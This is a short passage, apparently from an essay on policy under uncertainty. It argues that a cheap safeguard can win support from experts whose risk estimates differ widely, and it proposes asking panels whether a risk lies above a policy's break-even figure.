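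Some policies meet that standard even though experts disagree widely. If the safeguard cost $100 million instead of $10 billion, it would be worth buying at any risk above 0.1%. Experts whose estimates ranged from 0.5% to 25% would all support it, and nobody would need to know which of them was calibrated. They would still disagree about the $10 billion version. Organisers could ask panels whether they think the risk is above or below a particular policy's break-even figure, which requires less precision than giving a probability.
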